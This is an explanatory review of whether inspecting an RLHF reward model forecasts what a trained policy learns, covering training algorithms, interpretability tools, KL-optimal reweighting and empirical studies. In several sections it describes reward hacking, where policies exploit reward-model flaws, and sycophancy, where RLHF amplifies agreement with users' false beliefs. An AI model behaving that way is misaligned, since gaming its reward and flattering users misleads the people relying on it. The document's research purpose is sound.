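# Whether interpreting a reward model predicts what a policy trained against it learns

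## The question and the training process behind it

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. AI developers use that number as a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write more answers like those that scored well. Researchers call this language model the policy. The starting policy is the same model before this training begins.

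The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human readers, who could not judge as many answers as training needs. It may favour a trait that nobody meant to reward. A trait here means any measurable property of an answer, such as its length, the amount of flattery in it or the presence of a certain word. After training, the policy may show that trait far more often than before. The reward model exists before the policy's training starts, so researchers could in principle find out what its internal workings respond to and forecast what the policy will learn.

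Published views differ on how well inspecting a reward model predicts what a policy will learn. Nadaf (2026), in the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes that if a reward model encodes the wrong preferences, "an optimised policy inherits those preferences exactly, often amplified". If so, interpreting the reward model correctly is enough to predict which preferences the policy will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the opposite premise. They study judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers, with the grades used as the reward, and point out that a list of a judge's flaws does not show which flaw a policy will find.

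### From language model to reward model

The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out at textbook length, begins with a pretrained language model. Such a model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Its last component converts the final activations into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, engineers take that component off and put a small linear layer in its place, with one output instead of tens of thousands. The new layer usually reads the activations at the last token of the answer and computes

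r = w · h + b

where h is the list of final activations, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. Whatever the network has worked out about the answer can affect the score only through this weighted sum. For that reason Nadaf considers reward models easier to study than ordinary language models in some respects: there is one number to explain, and the weights w fix in advance which direction in the activations counts as "better".

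The training data consists of comparisons. A person, or quite often another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this expression, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the recorded choice has a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the probability is 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores towards the right order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic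 regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer on one prompt but not on another would therefore leave the reward model's fit to its data unchanged. A score of −7 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad, and a 3 on a cooking question doesn't mean a better answer than a 1 on a legal one. This matters for interpretation because part of the network may respond to the topic of the prompt and raise the score of every answer by the same amount. That part would seem to influence the score strongly, but it would not favour one answer over another.

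The labels are also relative. Lambert notes that a chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. So the reward model learns whatever distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones in the labeled pairs, including accidental differences.

### How a policy learns from the score

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. At each token, another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips its updates, so it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the intended direction. Most RLHF setups add a KL penalty, with strength β,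 which penalises the policy for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting policy, whichever answers the reward model scores highly. The trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact mathematical optimum.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives 1 to one answer out of four and 0 to the others, the accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If the judge accepts three out of four, each accepted answer gets only 0.58, so a rare success affects the update more than a common one. A trait that all four answers share to the same degree, or that none of them has, creates no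 difference in score for the update to reinforce. The original form of GRPO keeps a KL penalty, but Lambert reports that many recent setups for training reasoning models switch it off.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy. The policy writes n answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This shows with little compute which answers a reward model favors, but only among those the starting policy already writes. If 1% of the policy's answers have some trait, a batch of 16 contains at least one such answer only about 15% of the time. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers.

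Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers themselves, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the reference. The place of the score goes to an implicit reward,

β × log( probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy )

which is high for answers that training has made more likely. Nobody can open this reward up beforehand, because it comes into being only as the policy changes, and a forecast has to start from the comparisons in the data. DPO has a further complication that bears on forecasts. The gap between the two answers can widen while both become less likely, and Lambert mentions the suggestion that some of the lost probability goes to behaviour the data never contained.

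### Looking inside: a penalty for web addresses

To illustrate what the main tools do, suppose a reward model gives lower scores to answers that contain web addresses, and nobody knows this yet.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate the overlapping concepts. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry is an internal feature with its own direction. A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.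 If those texts are all full of "https" and slashes, for example, the researcher labels the feature "web address".

The resulting list of features is incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4, running on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, predicted text no better than a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The choice of training text also matters, since autoencoders trained on general pretraining text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Failing to find a "web address" feature is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ignores web addresses. Other methods also yield readable parts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with the autoencoder built in, so that the score is a sum over its features, and *Language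 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the belief that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful.

A probe is a simpler tool. The researcher takes activations from answers with and without web addresses and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that high accuracy does not mean the network uses the information. This warning is especially relevant to reward models because they are built from language models and retain a lot of knowledge that may not affect the score.

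Attribution estimates, without changing the network, how much each internal part contributes to the score. For a feature of the final activations, the contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by its direction's weight in the scoring layer. If the "web address" feature has an activation of 3 and its direction has a weight of −0.4, it contributes −1.2 points. For features in earlier layers, researchers can use the gradient (the slope of the score with respect to the feature), which accounts for what the later layers do.

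In an intervention, the researcher changes something and measures the result. They can set the feature to zero (ablation), add more of its direction (steering) or replace its value with the one from another answer (patching), and then run the rest of the network again. If ablation raises the score by 1.2 points, the attribution was right. Ablation might raise the score by only 0.5, for example because a neighbouring feature that responds to slashes accounts for part of the penalty. The researcher can also change the text itself, by deleting the address and scoring the answer again.

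Tools that take less work than interventions do not always predict what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations and probes do not in general determine the size, or even the sign, of an intervention's effect. On ordinary text, a network's activations vary only in certain directions, and an intervention can push them in others. Gradients supply the missing information. In tests on language models, they gave the right sign for 91–97% of single-feature ablations, compared with 17–35% for probes. However, Nadaf found that attribution did not predict the effects of patching in two public reward models.

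The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Guo and colleagues measure the slope of the output with respect to one specified edit, including the edit's effects through all the later layers. Nadaf adds up what each component writes directly into the final sum. This leaves out the component's effects through later components and how much the others would compensate if it were removed. Both methods are called "attribution", so a claim based on attribution needs to specify the method.

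### Two links

A forecast made from a reward model's internals depends on correctly inferring which traits the reward model favours (the reading link) and, from those traits, what the policy will do after training (the learning link).

The reading link can fail, as the example suggests, because the autoencoder misses a feature, the label is too broad, or the researcher mistakes a correlation for a cause. It can also fail when the interpretation was correct on all the texts examined. The audit distribution (the prompts and answers used to inspect the reward model) may contain web addresses only at the end of chatty replies, while the policy writes them inside code, where the feature hardly responds.

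A policy may not learn what the reward model rewards, even when the interpretation of the reward model is correct. For example, a reward model might in fact subtract a full point for each web address. If the starting policy includes an address in one answer out of a thousand, two answers to the same prompt will almost never differ in this respect, so the penalty will have almost no effect on training and any decline in addresses will be too small to notice. If addresses are common, the policy could avoid the penalty by naming the website without giving its address or by no longer citing sources, which are quite different behaviours for a user. Some other trait may also offer more reward for a smaller change, or the KL penalty may outweigh the gain from removing addresses. The policy distribution, the set of answers the policy produces, also changes during training. It can shift towards answers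 unlike any in the audit, including ones that exploit flaws in the reward signal while the intended quality stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

Whether a prediction about the policy comes true is, on its own, weak evidence of whether the researcher interpreted the reward model correctly, because the prediction can fail despite a correct interpretation or succeed by luck despite a mistaken one. Researchers also need to measure what the reward model actually rewards before they can attribute the result to their interpretation.

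### What a forecast has to name, and what it has to beat

A useful forecast names the trait that will change and the direction of change, and preferably its size and timing. An example is "The share of answers with a web address will fall from 8% to below 2% within 300 updates." A forecast such as "The policy's style will change" is too vague, because almost nothing could prove it wrong. Direction alone is a weak test, since a coin toss gets it right half the time. Some traits are also too easy to predict. Length bias is a familiar side effect of RLHF, so longer answers can reasonably be predicted without inspecting the reward model.

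The forecaster should also commit to the prediction before training. Lyu and colleagues did this for judges, recording which pattern they expected a policy to exploit first and, for some runs, the window of training steps in which exploitation would begin. Nadaf proposed a comparable test for reward models but had not run it. The test would deliberately leave one dimension of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, check whether the library flags the gap, then train a policy with PPO and see whether that dimension is the one that gets worse.

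The most direct alternative to interpreting a reward model's internals is to test the model from outside by scoring edited answers. A cruder test compares the average score of answers that have a trait with the average of those that lack it, but this misleads when the trait is correlated with another. If answers with web addresses contain more typos, the comparison also measures the effect of the typos. Asking a language model to rewrite each answer without the address only partly solves this, because the rewriter tends to correct the typos too.

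Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, avoid this problem by rewriting twice. They have the rewriter remove the trait and then put it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel on average, provided the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the reward model scores them independently of the trait. The method also separates the effect of adding a trait to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. These effects can differ substantially, so a forecaster needs the one that matches the change the policy is likely to make.

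This sort of outside testing requires someone to suspect a trait first. Examining the internals might have an advantage here, since a list of features can reveal a trait that nobody had thought to test, but the advantage may be small. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for a reward model's scores, uses edited answers to filter them, and found six possible biases in one reward model from 50 pairs of answers. Training an autoencoder on a single layer of an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes roughly 8 to 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, according to Nadaf, so the comparison should include computing time as well as accuracy.

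The other simple alternative uses only the starting policy. A few thousand sampled answers are enough to estimate its propensity for most patterns, meaning how often it produces each one. PPO and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, so ranking patterns by propensity already gives a rough forecast and takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues compare their predictions with both alternatives, the judge's error rate alone and the starting policy's propensity alone. A forecast from a reward model's internals should be compared with the same two.

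## What an ideal optimiser does with a reward model's preferences

If researchers have interpreted a reward model correctly and know how it scores every answer, predicting the policy depends only on the learning link. This link has an exact solution if training continues until the policy reaches the best possible balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Actual training usually stops well before that point, but its results can be compared with the exact solution.

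### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes answer y, π(y) the probability under some other policy, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

(average of r under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The term KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The policy with the highest value is

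π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to one. An ideal optimiser therefore only reweights answers that the starting policy could already write. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reduces the total unless π equals π*.

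Comparing two answers, a and b, to the same prompt removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The constant per prompt that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined therefore cancels here too, and has no effect on the ideal policy.

The scale of the scores does matter. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because the formula depends only on r/β. To predict how much shorter the policy's answers will become, a forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly the reward model prefers short answers to long ones, in the same units as β, and not just that it prefers them.

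GRPO is an exception because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any doubling of the reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies at which GRPO stops changing follow a different formula from the exponential one. With large groups, that formula divides the reward by its standard deviation under the previous policy, so a one-point gap counts for more on prompts where the scores are close together.

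### How far a single trait moves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the reweighting does to any measurable property of an answer. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has some trait and 0 if it lacks it. Under the ideal policy, the share of answers with the trait is the starting policy's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting share leaves

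change in share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting policy's answers. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger weights exp(r/β) than answers without it. When β is large compared with the differences in score, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β.

If p is the trait's starting rate, the exact result becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

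where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ the average weight of those without it. For large β, this is approximately p(1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by β. The gap determines the direction of the change. The size also depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a trait in half of the answers, 0.09 for one in 10% and about 0.0001 for one in 0.01%. Traits that nearly every answer has hardly move either.

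Equivalently, the optimiser multiplies the trait's odds by m₁/m₀. Suppose that having the trait adds exactly one point to an answer's score and that answers with and without it are otherwise alike. With β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. A trait that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, which rise to 0.82, a share of 45%. This shift raises the average reward by 0.35 points and the KL penalty by 0.20. Any further increase in the share would add more penalty than reward.

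| Starting rate | Ideal rate at β = 0.5 | Ideal rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 88% | above 99.99% |

The reward model's preference is the same in every row and column, but the resulting trait ranges from one that users would almost never see to one that appears in practically every answer. An ideal optimiser makes rare traits common when the penalty is weak.

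The covariance also reflects how the reward model scores other traits that tend to occur with the one being measured. If answers with web addresses also contain more typos, a penalty for typos reduces the share of answers with addresses, even if the reward model ignores addresses. RATE's double rewriting deliberately removes this influence, but a forecast of the policy has to include it. A trait's causal effect on the reward therefore does not determine how the trait's frequency will change without information about which traits occur together in the starting policy's answers.

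A gap in average scores can also mislead when β is small, because the exponential then gives extreme scores a lot of weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. Suppose all answers with a trait score 1, while 99% of the answers without it score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. The average gap is 0.95 points in the trait's favour. If 10% of answers have the trait at the start, its share rises to 14% at β = 2. At β = 0.5 the few answers that score 5 get most of the probability, and the trait's share falls to 0.4%. If the two groups' scores were swapped, the trait would have the lower average score but become more common at β = 0.5.

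Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule, which is exact rather than idealised. Choosing the best of n answers multiplies an answer's probability by n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. This factor depends on the ranking of the answers, not the scale of their scores. It never exceeds n, so selecting from 16 answers can raise a trait's frequency from 0.01% to at most 0.16%.

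The formulas allow forecasts without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting policy and weighted them by the exponential of their scores to approximate the ideal policy. The paper used these weights to estimate the quality of the answers, but they would also give the new rate of any countable trait. This method doesn't require knowing why the reward model assigns its scores, but it does require a list of traits worth counting, which internal features might supply. It also works poorly for rare traits, since a sample of 8,192 contains, on average, less than one answer with a trait that occurs at a rate of 0.01%. When β is small, a few top-scoring answers receive nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

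### From labellers' bias to sycophantic answers

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the people who compare answers. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, the bias statistic B is the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs.

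If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the average reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers in each pair. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair, the gap is one point. With β = 0.5, a gap of this size raises a trait from 10% to 45%, as in the table.

However, a majority for agreement does not guarantee that the reward model will score agreement higher on average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers win 70% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only one comparison in 5,000. Labellers still choose the agreeing answer 63% of the time, but the near-certain losses of the bad answers make B slightly negative, so the reward model learns to score agreement lower on average. Counting which trait wins more often in preference data can therefore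 give the wrong direction for the reward.

B also stops being equal to the gap when no set of scores fits the labellers' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put agreement 0.07 points behind correction. They prove that B still gives the right sign if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, even an average error of three percentage points requires B to exceed 0.33, roughly a 58% preference for agreement. Random mistakes by individual labellers matter less because they average out over many comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes these mistakes from systematic shifts, which enter the reward model, but notes that nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real systems.

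Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a published sycophancy test. Some prompts include a wrong guess, in the form "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and others challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored them. On 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

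The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n selection to answers from a different language model. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This confirms the theory only modestly, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test does show that a gap measured on answers one model wrote under instruction predicted how selection would change sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers. The two instructions may also have produced differences in tone, such as more encouragement or less hedging, so agreement may not account for the whole gap.

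There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting policy over the full set of prompts. However, Shapira and colleagues used existing models for both and did not train a policy against the reward models they had measured. Even if they had, the signs of the reward gaps would not have shown whether sycophancy would rise or fall overall, since correction scored higher on most prompts. Predicting the overall change requires the size of each gap and the starting policy's rate of sycophancy on each prompt.

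### When training stops early

In actual training, β is often much smaller than 0.5. A common default is 0.05, at which an ideal optimiser would multiply a trait's odds by about 485 million for a one-point gap, taking the trait from 0.01% to nearly 100%. Ordinary training runs are far too short for this, and the path training takes also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. In the ideal solution, k rounds of this are equivalent to dividing β by k. In experiments, the two approaches reached equivalent reward model scores, but the answers' true quality was significantly higher with the replacements.

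Early in training, one part of the ideal result survives. A small update that raises the probability of each answer according to its advantage changes a trait's share by approximately

step size × Cov(g, r)

This is the same covariance as before, with the step size in place of 1/β. A forecaster can therefore predict the direction of the first changes without assuming that training reaches the optimum, although their size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

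*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in 54 training runs. The researchers started with six partly trained policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and a reward model that favoured heavy formatting. They retrained the reward model to raise or lower its preference for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. A control version went through the same retraining with its preferences unchanged. Before any run began, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored the answers with the original and edited reward models, and computed the covariance between each trait and the change in score.

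After 200 steps, the forecasts had the right direction for all 20 changes on which the six starting points agreed, and they explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length. Wang and colleagues also made a second forecast by deleting one trait from an answer, leaving the rest untouched, and measuring how far the score fell. This is close to what a correct reading of the reward model would provide. Combined with data on which traits occur together, these measurements also gave all 20 directions but explained only 50% of the variation. Most of the difference came from length, which the raw scores captured but which was not among the deleted traits.

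Testing one trait at a time can also make a reward model's preference look much weaker than it is. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all of these together lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum. Separate tests miss most of this effect because either kind of formatting largely makes up for the loss of the other.

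The 82% figure relies on coefficients that Wang and colleagues fitted after the runs, one for each trait, to convert covariance into an amount of change. They had therefore predicted the relative sizes of the changes but not the absolute ones. When they reused the coefficients unchanged for three genuine upgrades of the reward model, the forecasts explained 66%. They also excluded two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set in advance, because 48% and 30% of the answers had reached the length limit, a problem that a developer would want to foresee.

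Varying β in the same setup showed how far training was from the ideal. The initial response was the same for every β, and it later levelled off at about half of what the exponential formula implies. In one experiment, the response's later course was consistent with a hidden penalty of 0.003–0.007 on top of the explicit β, which was 0.005 in the main runs.

The policy falls much further short of the ideal on rare traits, because it seldom writes them. Each run by Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt at every step, or 102,400 answers in 200 steps. If rates stayed constant, a trait that starts in 10% of answers would appear about 10,000 times, and one that starts in 0.01% would appear about ten times. In a controlled setting with obstacles and tools, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that whether GRPO teaches a model a new action depends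 on how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success with that action, which researchers can estimate beforehand. The paper's fitted relationship predicted results for training settings between those already tried, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have little effect on the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

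(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. This is because the gradient almost disappears when all the likely answers receive nearly the same score, and the proof shows that it cannot recover quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

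Low variance in the scores also limits how much any individual trait can move at first. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so Cov(g, r) is at most √(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation of the scores. This limit holds whichever features a researcher finds inside the reward model.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong public reward model as the ground truth to label comparisons, then trained five reward models on these comparisons, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the starting policy from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. They then brought all the scores to a common scale and trained policies for six epochs with a KL penalty of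 0.05.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half policy answers, half others | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, scores shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

True quality improved much more slowly when the policy was trained against the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores than against less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

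Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Multiplying scores by 0.001 is equivalent to multiplying β by 1,000 on those prompts, so even an ideal optimiser would have left the policy almost unchanged on half of the data. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, and the negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial sixth model. In a less contrived comparison, which left the ground truth's scores intact, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model improved more in true quality during the first couple of epochs than one trained on the ground truth. With longer training, this advantage faded, and reward hacking could start to reduce true quality.

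The relationship was weaker for a Pythia model with one billion parameters. The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.41, and it fell to 0.26 when the starting policy had learned from the same data as the reward models. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so inspecting a reward model alone cannot show how quickly a given policy will learn from it. A reward model that trains one policy quickly may barely affect another. In tests with several public reward models, the best one differed between starting policies.

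### Where errors in the reward model matter

A researcher's interpretation of a reward model may be correct on nearly all of the starting policy's answers and wrong on a few. How much those few matter depends on which answers training makes more common. Suppose every answer deserves a score of 0, but the reward model gives 1 to one of the starting policy's answers in a thousand. The reward model's average error on those answers is only 0.001 points. An ideal optimiser raises the share of overrated answers from 0.1% to 0.7% with β = 0.5, and to 96% with β = 0.1.

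*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a simplified mathematical model. The inputs are random vectors, and the true reward depends only on a vector's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first has to find that direction and then learn how the reward varies along it. Higuchi and colleagues assume that the policy is optimised perfectly, so the exponential formula holds exactly.

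They show that a small average error under the starting policy does not guarantee a good optimised policy. Their bound on the lost reward instead multiplies 1/β by the error on a set of inputs reweighted so that high-reward ones count for more. The bound also grows if the reweighted set poorly covers the region between the intended policy and the learned one. Lowering β brings more reward if the learned reward function is accurate, but it also magnifies the errors, so only a limited range of β values is sensible. The analysis covers a network learning a reward, not a person interpreting one, and includes no experiments on language models. However, the formula treats the person's errors the same way as the network's, so a mistaken belief about high-scoring answers distorts the forecast more than the same mistake about typical ones.

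Finite training again differs from the ideal optimiser when answers are rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, the training pressure on an answer equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage. An answer with a probability of 20% and an advantage of 0.3 is therefore under 60 times as much pressure as one with a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1. The ideal optimiser would eventually favour the second answer if β were small enough, but real training may settle on the first for a long time. Exposure, Lyu and colleagues' measure for flaws in a judge, also includes the starting probability.

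Shang and colleagues prove that a reward model's errors on answers that are improbable enough leave the policy almost unchanged over a fixed period of training. The guarantee only covers answers below a probability threshold, which shrinks exponentially as training continues. An error on a rare answer may therefore be harmless in a short run and still dominate the policy an ideal optimiser would reach.

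The covariance changes as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues show that a small increase in 1/β moves each trait in proportion to its covariance with the reward under the current policy, which may no longer resemble the starting one. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of this when they forecast how each edit would change the gap between the reward model's score and that of two stronger reward models. Their predicted ranking of the edits closely matched the actual ranking over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the planted edits had reversed, but that of the genuine upgrades had not. When they recomputed the covariance on answers from a later checkpoint, some incentives had grown and others had changed sign.

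## Reading reward models without training a policy on them

The formulas for an ideal optimiser take the reward model's scores as given. To explain why an answer gets its score, researchers have to interpret the network. Most published attempts don't train a policy afterwards, so they test only the interpretation itself. The oldest attempt did include training policies, though on simple games instead of text, and a correct interpretation of the reward predicted their behaviour poorly.

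### Learned rewards in gridworlds and Atari games

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives two reasons for studying a reward directly. If a trained policy behaves badly, its behaviour alone does not show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Goals may also be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without being able to predict any of the driver's turns.

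Their reward networks predicted the reward from images of a game. To see what the predictions depended on, they computed saliency maps, which give the slope of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. For larger images they used occlusion maps, which blur one region at a time and record how much the prediction changes. They then tested the guesses they had drawn from these maps on handmade images. The networks learned from the true reward for moves made by an expert policy, so noisy human labels cannot explain what went wrong.

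In a gridworld called CoinFlipGoal, an agent moves across an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent hides the block when it stands on it, so a correct calculation has to find the goal in the image from before the move. The saliency map showed that the reward model responded almost entirely to the image from after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, which gives 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. They confirmed this with the handmade images. The model gave nearly 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and nearly 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two.

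In a world with two goals, PPO agents trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one, even though the interpretation of the reward network was correct and seemed to imply that the reward would fail there. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, where the true rewards are 1 and 0. Standing on a goal still hides it, so reaching one still scored higher than anything else the agent could do. Making the shortcut harmful required a different, imagined world, with an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it.

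In the Atari game Seaquest, the occlusion map showed that the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network followed the ball instead. When the researchers hid the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became very noisy. They then trained policies with PPO, with these results on the true reward:

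| Game | Score display | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Hiding the display lowered the return by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the occlusion maps implied that it would harm training only with the Seaquest reward network. The return also fell for policies trained on the true reward, so hiding the display affected more than the reward networks, and with one figure per condition, some of the difference may be chance. Still, the maps correctly predicted which network's output would change but did not help predict which policy's return would fall more.

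Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive constant changes the output greatly but leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the output very little but send the agent to a different state.

Both examples assume an agent that simply maximises reward. Under a KL penalty, multiplying the scores by a large constant does change the ideal policy, just as lowering β would. Swapping two nearly equal scores at the top, however, hardly matters under the penalty. If two answers differ by 0.01 points and β is 0.5, exchanging their scores changes the ideal odds between them by only 4%.

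### Removing differences that cannot matter

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed simplifying a reward before anyone looks at it. Their method uses potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of the game. If an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the new reward is

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

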